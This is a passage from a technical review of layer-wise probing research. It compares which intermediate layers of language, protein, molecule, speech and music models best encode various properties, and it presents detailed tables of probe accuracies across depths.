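Skean and colleagues also describe a mid-depth "valley" in autoregressive models, but this is a valley in a different quantity. They took the vectors of all the tokens in one passage and measured how evenly these spread over different directions. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total spread that lie along each direction, the entropy is

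S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

S is 0.69 when two directions have equal shares and falls to 0.33 when one of them has 90 percent. A low value means the tokens of a passage have become alike.

Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, measure dimension across thousands of passages, using one vector from each. As the Pythia models trained, mid-depth dimension rose while mid-depth entropy fell. This could happen if all the tokens in a passage came to share information about the whole passage. They would then resemble one another more, while different passages became easier to tell apart.

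The entropy valley does not seem necessary for middle layers to outperform the last layer. Entropy stays high throughout BERT and varies much less across Mamba's layers than across Pythia's, yet BERT and Mamba both have intermediate layers that outperform the last.

### The place within the block

Trying every layer to find the best one is of limited use to someone who has to pick in advance, so Odonnat and colleagues looked for a fixed location that works across models. They tested three sizes each of Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. They took readings at eight places in each of the models' combined 284 blocks and tried each on 24 classification tasks, giving 54,528 combinations. The tasks cover 31 languages and include sorting Nepali news by topic, detecting sarcasm in Korean and recognising favourable reviews in Bulgarian. For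 each text, the researchers averaged the vectors over all tokens except special ones, such as those marking the start and end of the text.

The table shows percent accuracy for the usual reading, which is taken from the residual stream at the last layer. For other locations, it shows the change from that accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Blocks | Last layer | Residual stream at 60% depth | Second normalisation at 60% depth | Best location found |
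|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 55.5 | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 56.6 | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 57.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 16 | 56.6 | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 28 | 58.9 | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 59.9 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 59.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 60.9 | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
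| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 61.5 | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |
| Average | | 58.5 | +0.5 | +2.4 | +2.9 |

Taking the usual reading at 60 percent depth instead of at the last layer raises scores by only half a point on average, and lowers the smallest Llama's score by more than a point. Reading from the second normalisation layer at the same depth raises scores by 2.44 points on average, with gains in all nine models.

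This layer sits between a block's attention part and its feed-forward network. It takes the running total after the attention update, h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ), and rescales it for the feed-forward network to use. In these models, the rescaling divides each entry of a token's vector x by the typical size of that vector's entries, then multiplies it by a learned factor g:

xᵢ → gᵢ xᵢ / √(mean of the squared entries)

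Only the feed-forward network receives the normalised vector, a rescaled copy of the residual stream. The stream itself continues at its original scale. By the end of the block, it differs from the normalised vector mainly by one feed-forward update, so the two contain nearly the same information. The normalised vector's advantage probably comes from how that information is represented.

One possible reason is that, without normalisation, a few tokens with long vectors can dominate the average over a passage. Suppose a passage has two tokens with the vectors (3, 4) and (40, −30). Their average is (21.5, −13), which mostly reflects the second token because its vector is ten times as long. If every learned factor is 1, normalisation turns the vectors into (0.85, 1.13) and (1.13, −0.85), and both count equally towards the new average, (0.99, 0.14).

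Rescaling individual entries may also help the probe. The study penalised large probe weights, which made information in entries with small values harder to use. The learned factors can shrink entries that are usually large and enlarge ones that are usually small. The image half of the study gives this explanation some indirect support. There, the researchers first rescaled every entry to the same variance, a step the language protocol lacks, and the second normalisation layer was the best location in only 9.3 percent of cases. Skean and colleagues measured entropy inside the block and found that the mid-depth drop occurs mainly where the block adds its updates to the residual stream, which would fit a stream dominated by a few directions.

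A direct test would standardise the language models' residual stream in the same way and repeat the comparison. If most of the two-point gap disappeared, the normalisation layer's advantage would come from the scale of its activations, and developers could get the same advantage by preprocessing the residual stream.

The place within the block matters more than depth only in some comparisons. Moving the residual-stream reading from the last layer to 60 percent depth adds about half a point, and switching from the residual stream to the second normalisation layer at that depth adds about two more. But in eight of the nine models, moving the residual-stream reading from the last layer to its best depth adds more than choosing the best place within the last block. The largest gains require choosing depth and place together.

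The best depth for the normalisation layer is about 70 percent in the Qwen3 models and close to 50 percent in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Odonnat and colleagues chose 60 percent, the midpoint, after seeing these results, and chose the normalisation layer because it had done best on the same models and tasks. The gain on a new model would therefore probably be somewhat smaller than 2.44 points, although the consistency across three families suggests that much of the gain would carry over.

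### How much depends on the task

The half-point average for the residual stream conceals large differences between tasks. At 60 percent depth, averaged over the nine models, it improved on the last layer in 15 of the 24 tasks and did worse in nine:

| Task | Last layer | Residual stream at 60% depth | Second normalisation at 60% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish sentiment | 44.3 | +8.9 | +10.9 |
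| Bulgarian shop reviews | 50.2 | +6.1 | +8.9 |
| Hindi sentiment | 51.2 | +4.2 | +5.2 |
| English encyclopaedia topics | 91.3 | −2.2 | +0.5 |
| Korean sarcasm | 61.3 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| Topics of English tweets | 66.9 | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| Italian court cases | 54.8 | −5.4 | +1.2 |

Sentiment tasks gain most from reading an earlier layer, while several topic tasks lose. The topic tasks may lose because particular words often indicate a topic, and Cheng and colleagues found that information about individual words partly returns after the dimension peak. The normalisation layer does better than the last layer in 21 of the 24 tasks, but even that layer is more than two points worse on Korean sarcasm and tweet topics. The best depth therefore differs between properties even when the models, training objective and probing method stay the same.

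### How much the last layer loses

The last layer is often close to the best in absolute accuracy. Averaged over all models and tasks, the share of texts classified correctly is 58.5 percent using the last layer, 60.9 percent using the normalisation layer at 60 percent depth, and 61.4 percent using the best location in each model.

On this benchmark, though, a gain of that size is about the same as the gain from using a considerably larger model. Qwen3 1.7B, read at the normalisation layer, scores 57.6 percent, the same as Qwen3 8B read at its last layer. Odonnat and colleagues also ranked Gemma 3 against models trained specifically to produce embeddings. Among 11 entries, Gemma 3 12B came ninth when they read its last layer and third when they read the normalisation layer, with no extra training.

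A model's last layer can still contain content even when the probing score there is lower. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked three models that handle both text and images whether a picture contained, for example, a blue sphere. They then probed the scores the models assigned to possible next words. The highest scores still revealed the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned. The models compute those scores from their last layer, so that layer must still contain the information in some form.

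The amount of training data for the probe may explain why accuracy declines in the final layers in some studies but not in others. Cheng and colleagues trained their sentiment probes on 20,000 film reviews, and accuracy held steady up to the last layer. Odonnat and colleagues used the 8 to 16 training examples per label that their benchmark allows, and their last layer lost the most accuracy on sentiment. With so few examples, a probe can find only properties that account for much of the variation between texts. Thousands of examples let it also find properties that account for less.

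The two studies also use different models, languages and methods of reducing a text to one vector, so this comparison is only suggestive. If the amount of labelled data explains the difference, a developer with thousands of labelled examples would lose less by reading the last layer than the benchmark averages imply.

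## Protein language models on fifteen prediction tasks

In language models, the best depth differed between sentiment and topic tasks, but scores at different depths were often close. The differences are much larger in protein models. Within a single network, the best layer can be near the middle for one property and near the end for another, and choosing the wrong layer can lose most of the accuracy.

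A protein is a chain of amino acids, each called a residue. A protein language model is a network, usually a transformer, that learns from large databases of natural sequences without labels. Most learn by masked prediction. *Feature Reuse and Scaling* (Li, Amini and colleagues, 2024) describes a recipe that selects 15 percent of the residues in a sequence, hides two thirds of these behind a special marker, swaps a sixth for other amino acids and leaves a sixth unchanged. The model has to recover the original residues at all the selected positions. Other protein models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each residue from the ones before it.

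### Whole proteins and single residues

In residue tasks, a probe uses one residue's vector to predict a property of that position in the chain, such as whether it belongs to a helix or a strand (its secondary structure) or whether it binds a small molecule. In whole-protein tasks, the probe predicts a property of the entire chain, such as how brightly it glows, how well it withstands heat, where in the cell it works or what overall fold it has. For these tasks, the probe usually uses the average of all the residue vectors, although the model isn't trained to make this average useful.

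Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, testing 13 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Nine use masked training: five sizes of ESM-2, two of the newer ESMC, and the related models ProtT5 and ProstT5. The other four are autoregressive: ProtGPT2 and three sizes of ProGen2.

The researchers built 15 tasks from nine datasets. Twelve of the tasks are on whole proteins and three are on residues. At every layer, they fitted a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour probe, which predicts a label from the ten closest training examples. They scored numerical predictions with the Pearson correlation and classifications with the Matthews correlation. Both correlations are 1 for perfect predictions and close to 0 for guessing. Three models have no results on the residue tasks, which leaves 186 combinations of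 model and task.

### How often the last layer is best

The last layer gave the best score in 39 of the 186 cases (20.96 percent) with linear probes and in 30 (16.13 percent) with nearest neighbours. The models have between 6 and 36 layers, so if all layers were equally good and differed only by noise, the last would score best about 10 times. It did so three to four times as often, so the low percentages alone are weak evidence on whether intermediate layers are better.

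The distribution of those wins over the tasks is more informative. Each cell gives the number of models in which the last layer was best:

| Task | Models tested | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescence, bright or dark | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Fluorescence, brightness | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Superfamily | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Location in the cell, ten classes | 13 | 0 | 1 |
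| Membrane protein or not | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Solubility | 13 | 1 | 4 |
| Binding strength of GB1 mutants | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Stability, mostly designed miniproteins | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Stability, mutants of 64 proteins | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Source species | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Melting temperature | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Secondary structure, three classes | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Secondary structure, eight classes | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Binding sites | 10 | 1 | 1 |

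The zeros for fold and superfamily are hard to explain by chance, because the drops in score are also large. In ESMC 600M, the score for fold falls from 0.843 at the best layer to 0.217 at the last with linear probes, and from 0.806 to 0.301 with nearest neighbours. The drop in ESM-2 650M is smaller, from 0.851 to 0.778 with linear probes, and agrees with the earlier finding that distant relatives are easiest to find on ESM-2's plateau. For melting temperature, however, the last layer is the best in most of the models.

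Some of the largest drops occur because the probe fails to read information that is still present. On the designed miniproteins, the linear probe for ESMC 300M scores 0.766 at its best layer and −0.547 at the last, where its predictions are negatively correlated with the true values. A nearest-neighbour predictor still scores 0.729 at the last layer. In a curve averaged over models, this kind of probe failure would look like a loss of information.

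### Where the peaks fall

Joeres and colleagues found that scores on most whole-protein tasks rise steeply over the first few layers, peak anywhere between 10 and 90 percent of the model's depth, and then decline. Scores for fluorescence and the stability of designed miniproteins peak early, while those for fold and solubility peak relatively late. On residue tasks, scores mostly keep rising almost to the end. For example, ESM-2 650M scores 0.780 on secondary structure at its best layer and 0.776 at its last.

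An average over such tasks could peak in the middle layers even if no single task did, and the position of the peak would depend on which tasks were included. Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models*, averaged nearest-neighbour scores over six datasets, including fluorescence, solubility and secondary structure. The later layers scored best in nearly all of their models. Fluorescence could still have peaked early, because the average would hide it.

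In *QProtFuse*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used ESM-2 650M to search a database for proteins with the same annotation as a query protein. The best of the model's 33 layers was layer 15 for domains and motifs, 17 for catalytic activity, 29 for general function and 30 for protein function. The model, search method and scoring stayed the same, so the shift from 45 to 91 percent depth can only come from the type of annotation and the proteins.

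How performance changes with depth seems to depend at least as much on the choice of proteins as on the question asked about them. When Joeres and colleagues compared pairs of tasks on the same dataset, such as sorting proteins into two or ten classes by location, the two curves over depth were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.978. Yet the curves differ among three datasets that all concern some form of stability. The researchers suggest that melting temperature behaves differently because it depends strongly on the protein's species, and species differ in how often they use each amino acid. The first and last layers of a protein model are closest to amino-acid identity, so they suit this task unusually well.

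### Disagreement over mutations

Several of the datasets each consist of one protein and thousands of its mutants. Joeres and colleagues conclude that shallow layers are best for such data, perhaps because local context is enough to tell near-identical sequences apart. Other experiments cast doubt on whether shallow layers are generally best for this kind of data.

Vieira, Handojo and Wilke (2025), in *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*, tested all 30 layers of ESMC 300M on 40 mutation datasets. The last layer was most often the best, and when it wasn't, the second-to-last usually was. They used a form of linear regression that discards most of the features, which protects against the kind of failure seen with the miniprotein probe. Even in Joeres and colleagues' scores, the last layer of ESMC 300M is the best for mutants of GB1,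 a small antibody-binding protein. The early peak is well supported for fluorescence, but not for mutation data in general.

Li and colleagues found a third pattern in two older families of masked models, one transformer and one convolutional. Secondary structure prediction kept improving with depth. On most of the other tasks where pretraining helped, including location in the cell and melting temperature, scores rose over the first three to five layers and then mostly levelled off. Once scores level off, small differences decide which layer ranks first, so the exact position of the "best" layer means little.

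They also tested networks with random weights, a control that a layer curve needs. One task used single mutants of a virus's shell protein for training and mutants with more changes for testing. On that task, the pretrained models were not significantly better than the random ones, so a peak in its layer curve would not be evidence of what the model had learned.

The best depth also changes if the model scores mutations directly, without a trained probe. Researchers can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the original and the mutated amino acid, and treat an improbable mutation as harmful. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied the model's output step to every layer in seven model families and compared the scores with 217 sets of laboratory measurements. Accuracy generally improved with depth, with smaller gains towards the end in large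 models. In ESM3, which also takes protein structure as input, accuracy stayed nearly flat for the first 60 percent of the layers and rose mostly after that. The late layers probably help because the scores come from the task the model was trained on.

### Masked and autoregressive models

Joeres and colleagues report that performance drops less in the deepest layers of ProGen2 Small, ProGen2 Medium and ProtGPT2 than in the masked models, while ProGen2 Large behaves like the masked ones. Their scores support a difference only for some probes and tasks. The table shows the score at the best layer, followed by the score at the last:

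| Model | Training | Fold, linear | Fold, neighbours | Secondary structure, linear | Secondary structure, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 650M | masked | 0.851, 0.778 | 0.834, 0.560 | 0.780, 0.776 | 0.753, 0.736 |
| ESMC 600M | masked | 0.843, 0.217 | 0.806, 0.301 | 0.791, 0.787 | 0.749, 0.717 |
| ProtT5 | masked | 0.843, 0.704 | 0.795, 0.652 | 0.787, 0.783 | 0.760, 0.757 |
| ProGen2 Medium | autoregressive | 0.761, 0.719 | 0.729, 0.435 | 0.588, 0.567 | 0.555, 0.386 |
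| ProGen2 Large | autoregressive | 0.750, 0.709 | 0.683, 0.518 | none | none |
| ProtGPT2 | autoregressive | 0.766, 0.673 | 0.717, 0.604 | none | none |

Over all 12 whole-protein tasks, the average gap between the best and last layers with linear probes is 0.104 for the masked models and 0.045 for the autoregressive ones. With nearest neighbours, the autoregressive models have the larger gap, at 0.085 compared with 0.076. Much of the masked models' larger gap with linear probes comes from the two ESMC models and a few failed probes, so the training objective may not explain the difference.

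The autoregressive models lose more on secondary structure. A likely reason is that the last layer of a masked model predicts the amino acid at the residue's own position, whereas the last layer of an autoregressive model predicts the next one. Late layers that specialise in the next position would keep less information about the current one. Even at their best layers, autoregressive models score lower than masked models on this task, probably because their vector for a residue contains no information about the residues after it. These comparisons are tentative because there are only four autoregressive models, two of which were tested on residues.

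### Finding a layer by testing

Because the best layer is hard to predict, Joeres and colleagues built PLMSommelier, a software package that finds it by trial. The package fits a simple probe at every layer using 15 percent of a labelled dataset, then removes all layers after the best one. If several layers score within 2 percent of the top score, it picks the shallowest. It repeats the search with five random seeds and warns the user if the results differ.

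In tests with ESM-2 models, 15 percent of the data was consistently enough to find a layer that reached at least 95 percent of the best score. The shortened models ran up to six times faster on datasets where scores peaked at an early layer, and up to twice as fast on fold recognition. Their files were 42 percent smaller on average.

The savings in computation are more dependable than the gains in accuracy. With linear probes, the last layer reaches 95 percent of the best score in 109 of the 186 cases, so an earlier layer that meets that standard could still do worse than the full model. For melting temperature in ProtT5, for example, the last layer scores highest, at 0.835, and a layer at 95 percent of that would score only 0.793.

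The sample also has to be large enough. Fifteen percent of the smallest of the nine datasets is more than 1,800 proteins, far more than many laboratories have measured. *Leveraging Protein Language Model Embeddings for Catalytic Turnover Prediction of Adenylate Kinase* (Muir, Grosjean and Pinney, 2025) used 175 versions of one enzyme and found that earlier layers predicted its speed no better than the last. *KinForm* (2025) predicted speed across many enzymes and selected layer 26 of 34 in ESM-2 and layer 34 of 36 in ESMC, so laboratories with small samples can't rely on a fixed depth even for the same property.

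Someone with too few labels to choose a single layer could average the layers instead. In Pan and colleagues' retrieval experiment, the average of all 33 layers scored within one point (on a 100-point scale) of the best single layer on every task, and slightly beat it on one. Joeres and colleagues measured two geometric properties at each depth, intrinsic dimension and neighbourhood overlap, and neither predicted which layer would be most useful. This weakens the case for Valeriani and colleagues' label-free rule even in the protein models where it seemed easiest to apply.

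### A check on small molecules

Chemists use similar networks to predict how drug-like molecules behave in the body. *Unlocking Chemical Insights* (Pinto, 2025) tested five such encoders on 22 tasks, including absorption in the gut, toxicity to the liver and the time a drug stays in the body. One encoder reads molecules as text, another combines their structure with atomic coordinates, and three are graph networks that treat atoms as connected points. Pinto froze each encoder, gave every layer's output to the same prediction model designed for small datasets, and measured performance on molecules with unfamiliar chemical skeletons.

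An intermediate layer beat the last layer in 81 percent of the 110 combinations. Choosing the best one improved the score by 5.4 percent on average and by up to 28.6 percent. When Pinto instead fine-tuned each encoder up to a chosen layer and discarded the later layers, an intermediate layer did best in 71 percent of cases, with an average gain of 8.5 percent.

The 81 percent win rate for intermediate layers is not evidence that they work better. The encoders have 12, 15, 5, 5 and 4 layers, so if all layers were equally good, an intermediate layer (any but the last) would win about 84 percent of the time. The average gains also depend on picking the best layer after seeing the scores, and some of the datasets contain only a few hundred molecules.

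Comparing the two experiments gives better evidence that depth matters. Layers that did well in the frozen encoder tended to do well after fine-tuning too, with a median correlation of 0.60 across the 110 combinations. Noise in the fitting alone would not produce that agreement, although both experiments used the same test molecules. As in the protein models, the best depth varied with both the encoder and the task, and Pinto found no consistently best region of the network.

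## Speech and audio models

Speech models allow a cleaner test than protein models of how training affects the best depth. Meta's wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT have nearly the same architecture, and their smaller versions learned from the same 960 hours of audiobooks. They differ mainly in what they were trained to predict. Speech sounds can be decoded well up to HuBERT's last layer, but they become much harder to decode in the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0.

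### What the models learn to predict

In both models, and in Microsoft's WavLM, a small convolutional network turns the sound wave into one vector, or frame, for every 20 milliseconds. A transformer then processes the frames, with 12 layers in the Base versions and 24 in the Large ones. The model is trained to infer the content of hidden stretches of frames from the sound on either side.

wav2vec 2.0 takes its training targets from its convolutional network, before the first transformer layer. It rounds that network's output for each masked frame to one of a fixed set of sound units, then learns to pick the right unit from a list that includes wrong ones.

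HuBERT is trained in two stages to predict which group each hidden audio frame belongs to. Its developers first group frames by simple measurements of their frequency content and train a model to predict those groups. They then group the activations from that model's sixth layer and train a second model from scratch to predict the new groups. WavLM also predicts groups derived from HuBERT, but its developers add noise or a second voice to the recordings, and the model must predict the groups of the clean original.

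OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech paired with text. The encoder processes the sound and the decoder produces a transcript or a translation, so the training target comes from outside the recording.

### Speech sounds and words

Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, compared 15 speech models layer by layer, bringing together work from 2021 to 2024. The main measure is canonical correlation analysis. It starts from two descriptions of the same items, such as a layer's activations for about 7,000 short stretches of speech and labels showing which of 39 speech sounds, or phones, each one contains. It finds the weighted sum of the activations and the weighted sum of the label's numbers that correlate most strongly, then looks for further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If ρᵢ is the correlation of the i-th pair, the score is

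score = Σ αᵢ ρᵢ

The weights αᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for pairs that capture more of the original data. Like a linear probe, this method detects only what a weighted sum can recover. Pasad fitted the sums on one part of the data and measured the correlations on another. As a control, the comparison included transformers with random weights, whose activations changed little from layer to layer.

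In wav2vec 2.0, scores for phones and for words both peak in intermediate layers and drop considerably in the highest ones. HuBERT and WavLM hold both kinds of content nearer the top, with phones clearest in the final layers. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, found the same contrast with linear probes on the Base models. The table shows the share of frames whose phone the probe identified:

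| Layer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

HuBERT's last layer is as good as any other for phones, although the model was trained without phone labels. The late decline in wav2vec 2.0 fits the comparison researchers made between Image GPT and an autoencoder. When Pasad compared each layer with the transformer's input, the similarity in wav2vec 2.0 fell towards the middle layers and rose again at the end. The final rise was weaker in HuBERT and WavLM, and in Whisper's encoder the similarity fell through to the last layer.

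The geometry of wav2vec 2.0 changes at the same depth. In *InsideSSL*, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026) measured how evenly the frames of a recording spread over different directions, using the entropy measure that Skean and colleagues applied to language models. In most speech models, the score declined gradually from about 0.82 to 0.75, out of a maximum of 1. In wav2vec 2.0 Base, it fell sharply around layer 11, nearly to the level of a plain spectrogram. Neither pattern resembles the mid-depth dip in entropy found in autoregressive language models.

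Word content peaks deeper than phone content in some speech models but not in others. Pasad reports a gap of a couple of layers in data2vec, which learns to reproduce the averaged top layers of a second, "teacher" network. In Whisper, phone content peaks at an intermediate encoder layer, while word content rises up to the last one. The Whisper result needs care because Pasad analysed only the encoder, and the encoder's last layer is an interior layer of the complete network, which also has a decoder. In HuBERT, however, phones are clearest at the top layer, while Huo and Dunbar's word probes did best at layers 9 and 10 of 12.

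The training target's effect on the depth of best encoding is clearest for word meaning. Pasad compared the activations for each word with 41 broad categories of meaning, such as groups, acts and artefacts. The activations matched these categories best at layer 11 of 24 in wav2vec 2.0 Large and at layer 19 in HuBERT Large and WavLM Large, or relative depths of 0.46 and 0.79. Both are interior layers, but they are a third of the network apart, so a developer can't assume that the best layer in wav2vec 2.0 is also the best in the other two models.

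The choice of measure can also change the pattern found across layers. For phones in data2vec Base, canonical correlation shows two peaks, whereas centred kernel alignment shows a single peak at layer 4 followed by a steady fall. Pasad recommends canonical correlation because it matched each layer's performance on speech tasks better than the other measures tried.

### HuBERT's second stage

HuBERT's two stages share an architecture and a training method, so comparing them isolates the effect of the training targets. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained HuBERT Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base from scratch, saved copies during training and fitted small nonlinear probes to every layer of each copy. They trained one probe to identify phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words.

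At the end of stage 1, after 250,000 training updates, phonemes were easiest to identify at layer 5. After the same number of updates in stage 2, the best layer was 9. In wav2vec 2.0, whose type of target never changes, the best layer settled at 7 or 8 after about 20,000 updates and was still there after 650,000.

The whole upper half of HuBERT improved between the end of stage 1 and the end of stage 2. The average F1 score (1 is perfect) rose from 0.61 to 0.74 in layers 10 to 12, but only from 0.67 to 0.68 in layers 1 to 3. Stage 2 lasted 400,000 updates, so longer training may explain part of the rise in the upper layers. The use of nonlinear probes does not explain it, because linear probes found the same best layers and an even larger rise near the top.

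Phoneme information is clearest at different depths in the first-stage and second-stage models, which share a design but have different training targets. The second-stage model starts from new random weights, so this is a difference between two networks rather than a shift within one. A four-layer difference could be an accident of one training run, but Pasad notes that HuBERT's developers also found phone content lower in their first-stage model. A likely reason is that the second-stage targets come from layer 6 of the first model, next to the layer where phonemes are clearest, so they resemble phonemes more than the first-stage targets did.

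### Pitch, voices and conversations

Tanibata and colleagues also probed for four other properties. The table gives the best layer in the fully trained models, with its score in brackets:

| Property | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch in hertz | 1 (0.92) | 1 (0.89) |
| Pitch above or below the speaker's median | 5 (0.86) | 7 (0.85) |
| Boundaries between phonemes | 1 (0.79) | 4 (0.76) |
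| Position of the stressed syllable | 8 (0.88) | 7 (0.87) |
| Phoneme identity | 8 (0.83) | 9 (0.76) |

The two pitch tasks use the same recordings. The first layer is best for identifying a frame's pitch in hertz, which is a property of the sound wave. The best layers for judging whether that pitch is high for a given speaker, which requires some information about the speaker's range, are in the middle. This fits the idea that abstraction increases towards mid-depth, but the peak is slight, with relative pitch scores for all 12 layers between about 0.80 and 0.86.

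Retrieval experiments suggest a similar ordering for voices and content. In *INSPIRE*, Li and Lee (2026) used layers of HuBERT Large and WavLM Large to find the recordings closest to a query. Lower to middle layers worked best for finding other recordings of the same speaker. Intermediate to higher layers tended to work best for finding the second half of a conversation from the first half.

The conversation results show that the semantic content is limited. A search using WavLM Large's last layer placed the right continuation in the top ten results for 16.5 percent of queries. A system that transcribed and described the recordings, then compared the texts, did so for 62 percent. An earlier layer would probably have narrowed the gap, but Li and Lee found only moderate performance at any depth.

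### Words or only their sounds?

A probe that identifies the word "cat" may only be detecting its sounds. Huo and Dunbar tested this by removing phoneme information from the activations. They used a regression to estimate the average vector for each phoneme and subtracted that vector from every frame of the phoneme. For example, if frames of the sound "k" average (2, 5), a "k" frame at (3, 4) becomes (1, −1). In HuBERT's ninth layer, the subtraction cut the accuracy of phoneme probes from 86 to 28 percent. Always guessing the most common phoneme would be right 11.6 percent of the time.

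Word probes were initially right for more than 90 percent of frames at the best layers, and removing single phonemes did not change how their accuracy varied with depth. When Huo and Dunbar then removed triphones (sequences of three phonemes), accuracy dropped substantially in most layers. But at layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0, it stayed well above 50.3 percent, the accuracy possible by guessing the most common word for each triphone. These layers therefore hold information about words beyond the immediately surrounding sounds.

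That information need not be about meaning. In a long word such as "elephant", sounds outside the triphone could still help identify the word. Huo and Dunbar acknowledge that the models may gather context over longer distances without representing the word itself.

Earlier evidence suggested that the features are more phonetic than semantic. As Huo and Dunbar describe it, Choi and colleagues found that synonyms had much less similar activations than words that sound nearly alike. Huo and Dunbar object that the study used cosine similarity, which, like a count of neighbours, can miss information that is clear in only a few directions. The activations could therefore still encode meaning, but the objection is not evidence that they do. The match Pasad found with categories of meaning is also inconclusive, because anyone who knows which word was spoken can look up its category.

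Whole sentences provide somewhat better evidence. Pasad measured how similarly models represented pairs of spoken sentences, usually from averaged activations, and compared the results with human ratings of how close the sentences were in meaning. The highest correlation was 0.64, compared with about 0.4 for counting shared words and 0.77 for a text model. It came from a token that summarises the whole recording in VG-HuBERT, a version of HuBERT also trained on pictures with spoken captions. Averaged activations from a model trained with pictures came close, so they also capture more than word overlap. Whisper's encoder did no better than models trained on speech alone. The best-supported abstraction in speech models is from sound waves to phonemes and words, which is roughly where a language model starts.

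### Choosing a layer for speech tasks

For practical tasks such as transcription and recognising what a speaker wants, Pasad found that the best single layer was always below the top two layers. In most tasks it did at least as well as a trained weighted combination of all layers. The weights are a poor substitute for testing each layer separately. Their rank correlation with the layers' actual performance was 0.66, compared with 0.90 for the canonical correlation score for words, even though the weights were trained on the task itself.

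The last layers of wav2vec 2.0 can be a worse starting point for fine-tuning than random weights. When Pasad fine-tuned the Base model for transcription on ten minutes of speech, resetting the top three layers first cut the word error rate from 49.0 to 44.1 percent. With ten hours of speech, resetting only the top layer cut it from 11.3 to 10.9 percent. In Image GPT, by contrast, the later blocks improved the results when they were fine-tuned.

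Detecting synthetic speech is the speech task closest to monitoring a language model, but studies disagree about which depth works best. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reviews one earlier result that favours layer 16 of HuBERT Large and another that gives the highest learned weights to layers 4 to 7 of large models. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) cites a linear classifier that did best at layer 11 of 12 in WavLM Base. The disagreement may come partly from the use of learned weights, and possibly also from the recordings. If real and synthetic clips differ in their silences, a detector can succeed without analysing the voice, and *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* points out that earlier studies had not compared layers with and without silence.

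### Music and other sounds

Music models provide the best evidence outside speech. *What Makes a Good Layer?* (Kanatas, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them on 15 tasks. In the five masked models, performance peaked at a relative depth of about 0.30 for key, chords and pitch, 0.53 for properties such as genre and mood, and 0.64 for rhythm. Peak depth does not simply increase with abstraction, since finding the beat hardly seems more abstract than recognising a genre.

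The middle layer also beat the last layer in a comparison that did not involve picking the best layer afterwards. In masked models, the middle layer fell an average of 1.0 percentage point short of the best layer, and the last layer fell 3.5 points short. In the five autoregressive models, the average shortfalls were 3.4 and 6.3 points. The middle layer fell further short in these models because only a narrow band of layers performs well, and the position of that band differs between models.

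Two other models learned to match whole clips with their captions or with other views of the same track. In these models, performance on most tasks peaked near the last layer, though performance on key and chord tasks peaked earlier. This is only two models, but the result makes sense because their training directly rewards a good summary of the clip at the output.

Zhou, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Layer-wise Investigation of Large-Scale Self-Supervised Music Representation Models*, looked more closely at two of the masked models, MusicFM and MuQ. Both have 12 layers, and these were the best for each task:

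| Task | MusicFM | MuQ |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the singer | 1 | 1 |
| Identify the pitch | 1 | 2 |
| Identify the instrument | 3 | 3 |
| Identify the key | 3 | 5 |
| Classify the genre | 5 | 6 |
| Rate the emotion | 5 | 6 |
| Identify the singing technique | 6 | 7 |
| Label the parts of a song | 6 | 9 |

Singer identity is clearest in the earliest layers, before the lower to middle layers that worked best for speaker identity in Li and Lee's retrieval tests. For most tasks, the best layer is deeper in MuQ than in MusicFM, which has the same structure but different prediction targets. Unlike a comparison of HuBERT's two stages, however, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the targets.

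Intrinsic dimension predicted the best layers better in music than in proteins. On tasks other than key, chords and pitch, layers with higher dimension tended to perform better, with an average rank correlation of 0.76. In the autoregressive models, the dimension peak fell within the band of layers where genre, mood and rhythm were easiest to decode. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' results for language but conflicts with Valeriani and colleagues' rule of choosing the valley after the peak. Choosing a layer with the label-free measure that suited each type of task came within 1.0 point of the best layer on average, compared with 2.1 points for always choosing the middle layer. Kanatas and colleagues matched measures to tasks after seeing the results, so the advantage would probably be smaller on new tasks.

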